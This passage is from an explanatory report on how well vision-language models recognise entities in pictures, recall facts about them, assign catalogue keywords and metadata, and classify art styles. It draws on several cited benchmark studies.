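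The researchers inserted text into the models' reasoning to measure how much such a detail helps. They used pictures from the training and validation parts of ViQuAE and from PopVQA, which Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. PopVQA has 15,395 pictures of popular entities, of which about 64% show celebrities, 18% landmarks, 15% paintings and 4% brand logos. The models only had to name what was in the picture.

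GPT-6.1 Sol, which was given the picture and the right answer, proposed the distinctive details, or clues. Min and colleagues removed any clue that was not visible in the picture or that gave away the answer. They kept each remaining clue only if GPT-6 Luna could name the entity from that clue alone, without the picture.

They then picked questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, and for each took one attempt that ended in a wrong name. They found the first wrong guess in the reasoning and inserted either a clue, a general description of the picture or nothing. The model continued from that point eight times. The table shows the change in correct answers, in percentage points, compared with inserting nothing.

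| Inserted text | Before the first wrong guess | After the first wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Clue | +13.3 | +7.2 |
| General description | +2.1 | −0.7 |

The clue helped all four models in both positions. It helped less after the wrong guess, which fits the earlier finding that a model's own words make it more likely to repeat an error. The comparison includes attempts with nothing inserted, so random variation between attempts can't explain the gain.

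The design partly explains the size of the advantage, however, because every clue had already been enough for a strong model to name the entity, while the general descriptions didn't have to pass that test. The more informative result is that extra description barely helped, even though the models could sometimes name these entities.

The result is also limited to partly solved questions, where the model had named the entity correctly at least once. A clue may not help a model name an obscure bird if it never learned the bird's name. The models also received the clue as text, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have found it in the picture.

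Results from WorldVQA suggest that a model can notice a clue in a picture and still get the name wrong. Min and colleagues found at least one clue in the pictures for 30.4% of its English questions. On those pictures, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned a clue in its reasoning 62.2% of the time but gave the right name only 30.3% of the time. At least half of the attempts that mentioned a clue therefore did not give the right name, even if every correct attempt mentioned one.

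Sometimes the model saw the detail and misinterpreted it. In a picture of the Dead Sea, the clue was the rectangular evaporation ponds at the southern end. Qwen3.5-9B mistook them for an aqueduct or a system of channels, identified the lake by its shape and answered "Sea of Galilee". It is hard to say whether this error was a failure to see or to recognise. Min and colleagues later trained models to look for such clues.

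### A tree of tests

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) sorts examples with a fixed series of tests. It covers four open models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The questions came from PopVQA and from a set about plants and animals in photographs from iNaturalist.

One of their pictures shows a Pale Tussock Moth, which is native to Asia and Europe. When asked where the insect comes from, a model answered "the East Coast of North America". This example would go through the tree as follows.

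| Test | Question | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Is the insect in the image a Pale Tussock Moth? (Then the same question with three other insects.) | Any wrong answer: unknown entity |
| Fact from the picture | What area is this insect native to? | Right answer: success |
| Fact from the name | What area is the Pale Tussock Moth native to? | Right answer: unrecallable fact. Wrong answer: unknown fact |

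The model in the example answered yes to the correct name. If it also answered no to the other three insects, it passed the recognition test, and its wrong answer about North America led to the last question. If it then answered "Asia and Europe", it had stored the fact but did not retrieve it when shown the picture. If it was wrong again, Vo and colleagues would count the fact as unknown.

Another example ended at the first test. Given a picture of Mukden Palace in Shenyang, a model placed the building in Beijing. When the researchers asked whether it was Mukden Palace, the model answered no and named the Forbidden City.

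The tree also has a branch for pictures too poor to recognise, but Vo and colleagues created those pictures themselves. They took photographs that a model had recognised and added blur, noise and compression until the model no longer recognised them. They left this group out of the overall distribution, so their figures don't show how often an ordinary photograph is too unclear to recognise. Min and colleagues' figures don't show this either.

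The ranges below cover the four models and are shares of all examples, including those with correct answers.

| Outcome | iNaturalist | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Success | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

Unknown facts were usually the largest class of failure, and often the largest class overall. But the "unrecallable" class may be slightly too large. Vo and colleagues included the name in the question only after a wrong answer, and some models may have answered correctly the second time because the wording was different.

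### Why the two studies differ

Min and colleagues report shares of errors and Vo and colleagues report shares of all examples, so the figures need converting before they can be compared. On PopVQA, every model answered wrongly or failed the recognition test on at least 65.1% of examples, and unknown entities made up at most 22.7% of all examples. Unknown entities therefore account for at most 35% of the failures on PopVQA (22.7/65.1). On iNaturalist they account for at most 33%. Both shares are still far below 76.3%.

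The recognition tests explain much more. A model that reasons about a ViQuAE picture has to come up with the name, but in the tree it only has to confirm the right name and reject three others. Vo and colleagues drew those three at random from the same broad type, such as insects or landmarks. A model with only a vague idea of what a Pale Tussock Moth looks like could pass if the other three were a beetle, a wasp and a dragonfly. A model that guessed yes or no at random for each name would pass one time in sixteen.

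Results on PopVQA give a rough idea of how much easier a yes-or-no test is than naming. When Cohen and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to name the entities in PopVQA, it named 3,143, or about 20%. In the yes-or-no test, Vo and colleagues' four models passed on 77% to 91% of their PopVQA examples. The comparison is rough because the models were different, Vo and colleagues used only a filtered selection of the questions, and Qwen2-VL may have refused to name some celebrities. Even so, a gap this large suggests that Vo and colleagues' models would have failed to name many of the entities they passed on in the yes-or-no test.

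The order of the tests matters too, because a model can fail at both steps. If it can't name the moth and doesn't know where the moth lives, Min and colleagues would count the error as a misrecognition. Vo and colleagues would count it as an unknown fact if the model passed the yes-or-no test. They acknowledge that a model may pass that test while representing the entity too coarsely to answer a question about it.

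But an easy recognition test can't explain why so many answers stayed wrong after the models received the name. On PopVQA, the models gave the right fact from either the picture or the name for only 51% to 60% of the entities they had recognised. On iNaturalist the figure was at most 46%. Min and colleagues' models answered 84.9% correctly when given the name, even though these were entities they had failed to recognise, which would presumably be more obscure. Either Vo and colleagues' questions were harder or their models knew less.

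Both are likely. The iNaturalist questions include the height range of a sweet cherry tree (15 to 32 metres) and the habitat of the West Indian Fuzzy Chiton, a small sea creature. Vo and colleagues also replaced each picture with a white canvas and removed every question that any of the four models could still answer. This makes sense for a test of vision, but it also removes easily guessed facts, which a model is most likely to get right when it has the name.

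Min and colleagues' four models were newer than those in the tree study, and three were larger than most of them. They could also write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which let them write down a name and then use it. The grading also differed. Where an exact match wasn't enough, Vo and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, to judge the answers. If it rejected some correct answers about heights or habitats, the share of unknown facts would be too high, but it could equally have accepted some wrong ones.

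So the two results can both be right. A current reasoning model that gives a wrong fact about a well-known person or place has probably misidentified it. An older model that wrongly answers a question about an obscure species may well lack the fact. Finding out how much each difference matters would require running both sets of tests on the same models and questions, which neither group did.

### Known by name but not by picture

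In 13% to 21% of Vo and colleagues' examples, the model recognised the entity and knew the fact but didn't give it when it had only the picture (an "unrecallable fact"). Other researchers have studied this failure on its own.

Cohen and colleagues first asked each model to name the entities in PopVQA and kept only the ones it named correctly. They then asked about each entity by name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and by picture ("Who is the spouse of the subject in this image?"). LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly by name and 27.6% by picture. The scores were 65.6% and 53.4% for the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B, and 47.6% and 43.3% for Qwen2-VL. When a question asked for someone's spouse, parent or child, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture. In those cases the model had evidently recognised the person but not gone on to recall the relative.

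*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4V, on everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. For each model, they kept a question only if the model could name the thing in the picture and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions the model could answer from a meaningless image, such as random pixels. On the remaining questions, the models answered an average of 84.7% correctly when given only the name and 42.05% when given only the picture.

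The digit results show that obscure facts aren't the cause. A model that could read a handwritten 5 and add 5 and 17 often failed to add 17 to the digit in the picture. The models averaged 98.7% on these sums when the digit was in the text and 31.3% when it was in the picture.

The gap Ashok and colleagues report is probably too large because they kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly with the name in the text, which favours the name over the picture in the final comparison. Cohen and colleagues didn't select questions this way and found gaps of 4 to 18 percentage points.

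Newer models still do worse when given a picture of something than when given its name, at least for things less familiar in the English-speaking world. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected 3,216 pictures of 1,090 cultural concepts. These are kinds of thing, such as regional dishes and the nadaswaram, a South Asian wind instrument, rather than unique named entities. GPT-5.2 could explain 90.5% of the concepts when given their names, but scored 44.6 out of 100 at recognising them in pictures. On factual questions, it scored 67.7 when given the name and 40.2 when given a picture.

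That last difference includes pictures that GPT-5.2 did not recognise, so it can't be compared with the gaps that Cohen and colleagues found. Nikandrou and colleagues had also removed factual questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture, which may have lowered its picture score in particular. But larger models didn't close the gap in recognition. Qwen3-VL's score for explaining a concept from its name rose from 56.2 with 4 billion parameters to 77.4 with 32 billion, while its recognition score rose only from 34.6 to 36.3. The larger model had apparently learned much more about the concepts without getting much better at recognising them.

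### Recognising the entity too late

A model can name the glacier in a picture, and give its country when the name appears in text, yet fail to give the country when asked about the picture. One explanation is that the model recognises the glacier too late to retrieve facts about it. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers in order. When the text contains "Perito Moreno Glacier", early layers add facts associated with the name, such as Argentina. An image token may not represent the glacier clearly until the middle layers, after it has passed the layers that would have added those facts.

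The idea comes from research on text. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that language models work out the first step of a two-step question in their lower layers and the second step in their upper layers. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact that the second step needs. When the researchers copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one, the model could often complete the second step after all.

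Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (*Too Late to Recall*, 2025) looked for the same problem in VLMs. They disrupted the entity's tokens with noise and measured which layers mattered most for the answer. In text-only language models, early layers at the name and later layers at the end of the question were both important, but in three LLaVA models only the later layers were. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both sets of layers mattered, whether the entity was given as a word or a picture.

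They then took questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its original text-only language model got right. They copied the output of early layers from the text-only model, which had received the name as text, into the LLaVA model. This repaired 35% of the errors on average. Copying the same output into a random position repaired 16%, so only about 19 percentage points of the gain depend on using the right position. The result supports the explanation, but most of the errors remain unexplained.

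For further evidence, Cohen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on one picture, such as LeBron James, and at a chosen layer replaced its image tokens with those from another, such as the Spotify logo. The model always named the second picture if they made the swap at layer 14 or earlier. It usually named the first only if they waited until about layer 20, well past the middle of the network. The model therefore seems to read the identity from the image tokens in its middle layers, which leaves few layers for finding a fact about the subject.

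Another of their results fits the explanation less well. If late recognition causes the gap, entities that a model recognises early should have a smaller one. Cohen and colleagues compared entities recognised early and late in two versions of LLaVA-MORE, a newer relative of LLaVA. With a CLIP encoder, the gap was 18.2 percentage points for entities recognised early and 15.4 for those recognised late. With a SigLIP encoder, it was 18.3 and 17.0. Early recognition didn't narrow the gap, perhaps because the information still didn't reach the question's tokens until the middle layers.

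The layer at which recognition appears also depends on how researchers look for it. Venhoff and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer to predict which of 50 general categories a picture showed, and for Gemma-3-12B it did well from the first layers on. Shahgir and colleagues examined the same model with Logit Lens, which looks for words, and could not read "star" until about layer 34. Veikherman and colleagues similarly found that image tokens for a plate gave "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on. Information that a classifier can use may be present long before it takes the form of a word.

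Some of the difficulty is unrelated to images. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that text-only models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning turned off, correctly answered only 37% to 64% of questions that required combining two facts from memory, although they knew each fact separately. A VLM that has to go from a picture to a name and then to a date may fail partly for the same reason.

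### Writing the name down first

If the name arrives too late, the model should do better when it writes the name before answering, because the name is then part of the text and the early layers can process it like any other word. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on 14 models, asking each 1,000 questions about entities it had identified correctly. For models built by adding vision to an existing language model, the "by name" columns show the original language model's scores. For Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, they show the same model's scores on text.

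| Model | By name | By picture | By name, with reasoning | By picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse when shown a picture of something than when given its name, though a gap as small as GPT-4o's could be partly due to chance. For the LLaVA and Pixtral models, some of the gap may also come from training on images, which can change the knowledge stored in the language model. But reasoning closed or nearly closed the gap for both Pixtral models, which knowledge lost in training would not explain on its own. Reasoning didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose answers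 often became less structured.

This may also partly explain why Min and colleagues found so few errors after correct recognition. Their models reasoned before answering, so they could usually name what the picture showed and then recall the fact from the name. For such models, getting the name right is the harder step.

### What a name cannot supply

Recognition also appears to be the main obstacle in a newer and broader test. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on a new benchmark of 30,000 questions, each paired with a picture. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 57.1%. Many of the pictures contain several entities. A question may identify one of them by its appearance and ask for a fact about it, or give a fact and ask what the matching entity looks like in the picture. When the researchers supplied the entities' names, accuracy on these two kinds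 of question rose by about 39 percentage points.

Some of that rise may have occurred because GPT-4o refused to identify people until it was given a name. Some of the pictures come from a collection of celebrity photographs, and on questions that single out an entity by its appearance, GPT-4o scored 10.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.2%. If GPT-4o was refusing, the gain would not show that it had failed to recognise anyone.

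Names added only about 1 percentage point on a third kind of question, which asks about something visible in a different picture of the same entity, such as what a person wore at a particular event or how a building looked in an earlier period. A model may identify the entity correctly and have been trained on a lot of text about it, but still lack information about how it looked on another occasion.

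## How reliable are the keywords and style terms they assign?

Recent models seldom mention an object that isn't in the picture, so a keyword such as "umbrella" is usually correct. They are much less reliable on catalogue terms that depend on where or when something was made, or who made it. In a 2026 test with museum objects, the best of nine models got only about half of the fields right. For art style, GPT-5 and Qwen3 chose the reference label about 70% of the time when given five related painting styles. Art historians seem to agree with those labels about as often, so some of the remaining 30% may be due to errors in the labels.

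### What counts as a correct keyword

An archivist might tag the Seattle photograph "umbrella", "rain", "dog" and "Seattle", while a model returns "umbrella", "wet weather", "pet", "Seattle" and "street". All five of the model's keywords suit the picture, but only two of the seven different keywords are on both lists. The model scores 2/7, or 29%, on Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure that M3-VQA uses.

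Part of the problem is wording, since "rain" and "wet weather" mean much the same. To allow for this, researchers can use a language model to turn both lists into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are. The score depends heavily on which measure is used. *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* (Arana-Catania and Jefferies, 2026), a study at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, tested five models by having them write catalogue records for 87 scanned dissertations, mainly from the 16th and 17th centuries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5's records in the library format MARC scored 0.32 for overlapping words and 0.81 for similar meaning.

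They also compared the models' output with 13 records that cataloguers had recently redone more thoroughly. GPT-5 scored only 0.12 and 0.55 against these. A more thorough record contains more for a model to miss or word differently. The original references may also have been unusually easy to match, because GPT-4.1 had converted them from catalogue cards into the same format. These figures show how much a score depends on the reference, but they are weak evidence of how well models tag pictures, because scans of old dissertations are very different from photographs.

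The archivist also left out the street, just as the earlier reference list left out the leash. Such gaps can lower the measured precision a lot:

measured precision ≈ true precision × share of suitable keywords on the human list

If 90% of a model's keywords are right but the human list contains only half of the suitable ones, the measured precision will be about 45%. This estimate assumes that the model's correct keywords are no more likely to be on the human list than any other suitable term. People and models probably both favour the obvious things, which would bring the measured precision closer to 90%. But a keyword's absence from the human list is weak evidence that it is wrong, so someone has to check it against the picture.

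Real catalogues have many such gaps. *CHICO* (de Oliveira and Costa, 2026) is a dataset of 60,397 records with images from Europeana, a portal for Europe's museums, libraries and archives. The institutions often left the description field empty, and the descriptions they did write aren't reliably complete. Some contain facts that neither the image nor the other fields can confirm, so de Oliveira and Costa keep the descriptions for comparison but don't treat them as correct answers. A model may likewise fail to reproduce a human tag because the tag can't be inferred from the picture.

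Many archives avoid the wording problem with a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list with an approved term for each concept, such as the Getty's Art & Architecture Thesaurus. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) uses the Getty's terms to study searches in three historical photo archives. Activities make up 11% of the terms analysed for the Catalan press photographer Josep Maria Sagarra, but 40% of those for FAIR Photos, a collection from several European institutions. A model that was good at objects but poor at activities would therefore look better on Sagarra's pictures. A shared vocabulary also doesn't supply terms that the cataloguer left out.

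### Searching by keyword

Researchers can test whether the keywords help someone find the picture, instead of marking each one. Nakata, Miyashita and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5-13B in *Rethinking Sparse Lexical Representations for Image Retrieval* (2024). The model wrote several captions for each photograph, and the researchers searched the captions for a keyword using BM25, a standard text-search method that gives rare words more weight. They compared this with searches that used scores from CLIP or a similar system, ALIGN.

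In another version, they also cut each photograph into halves, quarters and ninths, had LLaVA caption all 17 pieces, and added those captions to the text. This gave the model a closer look at small objects.

The search terms were the object and scene labels that came with three public collections. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every picture with the label ranks above every picture without it.

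| Collection | CLIP | ALIGN | LLaVA captions | Captions with crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.382 | 0.398 | 0.666 | 0.682 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.587 | 0.622 | 0.722 | 0.765 |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.523 | 0.543 | 0.535 | 0.619 |

The captions worked much better on COCO and somewhat better on PASCAL VOC. On NUS-WIDE, a collection of web images, they beat ALIGN only with the crops. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's own vision encoder, so a better encoder can't explain its lead over CLIP. Describing each part of the picture seems to have made it easier to find objects that aren't the main subject.

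The order reversed when Nakata and colleagues searched with whole sentences. On COCO, the intended photograph came first 27.3% of the time with LLaVA's captions and crops, 33.9% with CLIP and 40.2% with ALIGN. CLIP and ALIGN can match a paraphrase, while a word search needs the same words. As with incomplete tags, the test could also count a fitting result as wrong. For "A bunch of bananas sitting on top of a wooden table", the search returned a photograph of bananas on a wooden table with a man standing nearby, which counted as a failure because the sentence came from another picture. Once the researchers added "cup", "banana" and "keyboard" to the search, the intended picture came first.

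These results are mainly of historical interest, because LLaVA-1.5 makes far more mistakes than current models. Invented keywords also have little effect on scores in a search test. If a model wrongly adds "bicycle" to the keywords for the Seattle photograph, the mistake affects only searches for bicycles.

### Draft records for archives

Archives also need whole catalogue records, which newer studies have examined. For *‘Appears to be about’* (March 2026), Wise, Fenlon and colleagues checked 140 records that ChatGPT had written with GPT-4o for items from a community organisation's archive. They found that about 70% of the elements (individual fields such as title or subject) were accurate. Most records were substantially complete but often vague, and ChatGPT filled in the same fields inconsistently from one record to the next. Wise and colleagues conclude that the records can serve as rough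 drafts that need considerable human work. The 70% figure covers all elements together, so accuracy for subject keywords alone could be higher or lower.

Readers can also judge a record. *ArchiveGPT* (Abele, Anders and colleagues, 2025) compared entries by specialists with entries by InternVL2, an open model from 2024. Both filled in the same template for 40 photo cards from a German archaeology archive, each with one or more prints and a written label. Then 139 people, 29 of them archive or archaeology experts, rated all 80 entries without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the specialists' entries as more accurate and more useful.

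The raters told the two apart only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and experts did not do significantly better than the others. Readers without the label would therefore often miss that a model had written an entry, which is a problem if they use the style of the text to judge how far to trust it.

InternVL2 wrote three versions of each entry, and a person chose the best one, avoiding any with typing errors or mistakes that a non-expert could spot. An expert then checked the German translation. These steps favoured the model in the comparison, and its unselected output was presumably worse. The raters saw the photographs without the labels, so Abele and colleagues measured how accurate the entries seemed, which may differ from how accurate they were.

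### Where a museum object comes from

Some fields in a museum record require more than a list of what is visible. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pictures of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, including ceramics, paintings, metalwork and sculpture. The models had to fill in five fields in their own words from the image alone. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then judged whether each answer was compatible with the museum's record.

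The last column shows how often two people agreed when they judged the same sample of answers. They checked the answers against a record, so the figures don't show how often two curators would agree about an object.

| Field | Models' scores | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 22–37% | 82% |
| Culture | 44–65% | 95% |
| Period | 40–59% | 86% |
| Place of origin | 42–55% | 90% |
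| Creator | 27–42% | 89% |

The low scores for titles are partly due to differences in wording. Museums often use a short object name, while the models added visual description, and people disagreed about whether to accept the added description. People rarely disagreed about culture, so the models' errors there are more likely to be real.

The models got all five fields right for only 2% to 8% of the objects. If a model's errors in different fields were unrelated, the figure would be lower, between 0.6% and 3.1%. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the models recognize a few objects as a whole and do poorly on the rest. When a model got the creator right, it got at least one other field wrong 84% of the time. For example, one model correctly named the Union Porcelain Works as the maker of a serving dish but gave its culture as European, which described the dish's style rather than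 its origin.

The museums had left some fields empty. For these, the judge accepted answers such as "unknown" and rejected any definite answer. The models were right 56% to 72% of the time by this rule, so they gave a definite answer 28% to 44% of the time. Some of those answers could be true, but museums mark a guess as tentative when they lack evidence, and a catalogue that printed the models' answers as facts would mislead its readers.

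The test probably understates what the best models can do. It includes GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The judge was also slightly stricter than human reviewers. On a sample that the reviewers checked in full, they accepted 45.9% of the fields and the judge accepted 42.3%.

An average over fields can also hide the errors that matter most. *Hybrid Metadata Extraction from League of Nations Index Cards* (2026) argues from experience with an archive in Geneva that institutions should set a separate standard for each field. A slightly wrong subject heading may do little harm because people use it to explore a collection, but a single wrong digit in a file number breaks the link between two records.

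### GPT-4o and art styles

Style terms are a hard kind of keyword because the evidence for them is spread across the whole picture. In the earliest broad test of VLMs on this task, Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?*, asked four models which style or period a painting belonged to. They used three collections:

- WikiArt is a large online collection that sorts paintings into 27 styles.
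- JenAesthetics contains oil paintings from 11 periods, of which they could obtain 1,576.
- ArTest is their own set of 147 works that art historians chose as important or hard to classify.

The models answered in their own words, and CLIP's text encoder matched each answer to the closest label. CLIP can't write answers, so it chose from the list of labels.

| Model | WikiArt | JenAesthetics | ArTest |
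|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.62% | 47.24% | 65.31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.36% | 38.79% | 34.01% |
| CLIP | 24.57% | 36.04% | 36.73% |
| OpenFlamingo | 19.77% | 25.25% | 23.13% |

All four did much better than chance, but a specialised classifier from 2022 reached 71.24% on WikiArt. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on WikiArt's own labels, whereas GPT-4o had to infer how WikiArt divides up art history.

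GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely between styles. When it labelled a WikiArt picture ukiyo-e, the Japanese style of woodblock prints, it was right 90% of the time. Its precision was 87% for Northern Renaissance and 83% for Rococo. All four models had zero precision for Action Painting and New Realism. On JenAesthetics, GPT-4o found 70% of the Impressionist paintings but only 19% of the Mannerist ones. Strafforello and colleagues suggest that the best results are for styles that lasted a long time and produced many paintings.

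Some of GPT-4o's wrong answers were too general. In ArTest it labelled Picasso's Analytical and Synthetic Cubist works "Cubism" and Early Renaissance paintings "Renaissance". These answers counted as wrong because the collection has separate labels for the narrower styles. Other errors were more serious. GPT-4o classed *Marrakech*, a Color Field painting by Frank Stella, as Op Art, a style based on optical illusions. The art historians consider this a striking mistake because Stella introduced deliberate irregularities that set the work apart from Op Art.

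### Famous paintings and shared labels

GPT-4o did best on the set that art historians had chosen for its difficulty, probably because these paintings are famous. Its answers often included the artist and title, as with *Las Meninas* by Velázquez and *The Scream* by Munch. A model that recognises *The Scream* can recall from text that it is Expressionist, without judging the brushwork or colours.

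Two other results support this explanation. CLIP picked the right painter for 63% of the pictures in ArTest but only 26% of those in WikiArt, although WikiArt also has far more painters to choose from. And when Strafforello and colleagues gave LLaVA each picture's painter and year, its accuracy on style rose from 34% to 46% on ArTest and from 39% to 59% on JenAesthetics. It didn't rise on WikiArt, which includes many lesser-known painters, such as Zinaida Serebriakova. A painter's name evidently helps only if the model has learned something about that painter. A high score on famous works is therefore weak evidence that a model will correctly label an unsigned painting in a local museum.

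A model can recognise the painter and still get the style wrong. ArTest has works by Picasso from 1895 to 1973, in styles including Realism, Pointillism, Symbolism and several forms of Cubism, so a model that always answered "Cubism" for Picasso would often be wrong.

The categories also overlap. Many of the paintings in ArTest helped to start a new movement, so they have features of both an older and a newer style, but only one answer counts as right when a collection has one label per painting. CLIP often confused Impressionism with Post-Impressionism, or Baroque with Rococo. Strafforello and colleagues regard these mistakes as sensible, unlike CLIP's classification of the *Mona Lisa* as Minimalism, though accuracy scores count both kinds of error equally.

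### Newer models and art historians

In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Qwen3, Molmo2 and LLaVA-1.5 on easier questions. The models chose one of five listed styles, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Set of five styles | GPT-5 | Qwen3 | Molmo2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern art | 69% | 71% | 51% | 39% |
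| Modern art | 74% | 73% | 65% | 29% |
| Architecture | 88% | 84% | 64% | 72% |
| Very different art styles | 90% | 93% | 82% | 78% |

These figures can't be compared with GPT-4o's 51.62%, because GPT-4o had no list of options and WikiArt has 27 styles. In the last row, where the options were five very different styles, GPT-5 and Qwen3 were right at least 90% of the time. The other two sets of artworks also come from WikiArt, so most of the models' errors on them must come from confusing similar styles.

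GPT-5 recognised Northern Renaissance art 88% of the time but Rococo only 48%. Among modern styles, it did well on Minimalism (89%) and Fauvism (87%) but poorly on Color Field painting (49%). The best result in architecture was 97%, for Gothic buildings. Qwen3 had similar strengths but scored 58% on Realism, against GPT-5's 76%.

High accuracy on one style can be misleading. LLaVA-1.5 correctly labelled 99% of the Abstract Expressionist works, but only because it gave that label to most modern art. It recognised 4% of the Cubist works.

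To see how far people agree, six art historians labelled 50 of the early modern works. Limpijankit and colleagues report the agreement as kappa, which removes the part that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.52 among the historians and averaged 0.55 between each historian and WikiArt. If the historians used the five styles about equally often, chance agreement would be 20%, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that a historian chose WikiArt's label for about 64% of the works (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.55). The model had matched WikiArt on 70% of these works because the researchers picked seven successes and three failures for each style.

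This doesn't make the model a better judge of style than an art historian. WikiArt's labels have been online for years, so a model may have learned them, including their peculiarities. For example, the historians said that WikiArt doesn't clearly separate Romanticism from Realism. Above roughly this level, a higher score may mean only that a model is better at predicting WikiArt's labels.

### What the models look at

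Limpijankit and colleagues also wanted to know which features of a picture led the models to a style. They cut each artwork into 16 patches and asked the model for the style of each patch. At the moment when the model was about to write the style's name, they recorded its internal vector. They then looked for 128 recurring patterns, called concepts, that could be added together to rebuild these vectors:

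patch vector ≈ a₁ × concept₁ + a₂ × concept₂ + … + a₁₂₈ × concept₁₂₈

The weights, a₁ to a₁₂₈, can't be negative, and the method keeps most of them near zero so that a few concepts account for each patch. To see what a concept stands for, researchers look at the patches where its weight is highest. These patches might all show pastel colours, or fog over mountains.

For Qwen3, the weights alone could be used to predict the model's answer for a patch with up to 95% accuracy. Blurring the four patches of a full picture most closely tied to the model's correct answer lowered the probability of that answer more than blurring four random patches did. The concepts therefore seem to affect the answer.

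The art historians rated how well 24 patches for each concept belonged together, and gave 93 of the 128 concepts (73%) at least three points out of five. They then saw whole artworks with a mixture of concepts the model had used and randomly chosen ones, without knowing which were which. They judged 71% of the model's concepts relevant to the style it had predicted, compared with less than 10% of the random ones. The historians belonged to the research team, but because this second test was blind, bias is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

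The model linked trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. A forest alone doesn't make a picture Romantic, though Romantic painters often painted nature. A style keyword from a model may therefore partly describe what the picture shows.

One concept consisted mainly of black-and-white prints, many by Gustave Doré. It contributed to the model correctly classifying a colour painting by Rossetti as Romanticism, but also to it wrongly classifying Bruegel's *The Triumph of Death* as Baroque. The historians could make sense of its role in the Rossetti only when they considered it together with the other concepts the model had used.

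### Who painted it, a person or a machine?

A model that recognises a painter might also be able to say who made an unfamiliar work. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, tested six models on 39,530 WikiArt pictures by 128 artists. For each picture, they asked "Is this a real painting from" the correct artist, which should get a yes, and the same question with a randomly chosen artist, which should get a no.

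GPT-4.1-mini answered no to nearly everything, and Pixtral-12B mostly answered yes. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B did best overall, getting more than 70% right on both questions. That isn't impressive for a yes-or-no test, especially since a random artist is usually easy to rule out.

Fu and colleagues then made imitations by having GPT-4.1-mini describe each picture and giving the description to three text-to-image models, which each generated a new picture in the same artist's style. The right answer to both questions was no for every imitation. Three multimodal models rejected almost all the imitations from two of the generators, Flux and F-Lite. They accepted Stable Diffusion's imitations more often, even though it tended to overuse an artist's best-known features. For example, it added the swirling sky of *Starry Night* to Van Gogh scenes that had none.

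GPT-4.1-mini scored best on the imitations and rejected over 95% of those made by Stable Diffusion. But it also rejected most of the genuine works, so its score is poor evidence that it can tell imitations from genuine works. Llama-3.2-11B's results are better evidence of that ability, because it accepted most of the genuine works and rejected most of the imitations.

The results for individual artists suggest that the models were also reacting to the name in the question. M.C. Escher ranked last of the 128 artists on genuine works and first on Stable Diffusion's imitations. Dalí rose from 127th to 4th, and Leonardo da Vinci from 104th to 3rd, while the less famous Gustave Loiseau fell from 17th to last. One would expect this pattern if the models tended to answer no whenever the question named a very famous artist, whatever the picture showed.

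None of the six models identified the *Mona Lisa* as a real Leonardo. It seems unlikely that all six failed to recognise it. The word "real" may have led them to treat the image as a possible copy, or they may have interpreted the word literally, since a digital image isn't a painting. An open question such as "Who painted this?" would avoid the problem, and Fu and colleagues recommend it for future tests.

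## Can they write a prompt that recreates the image?

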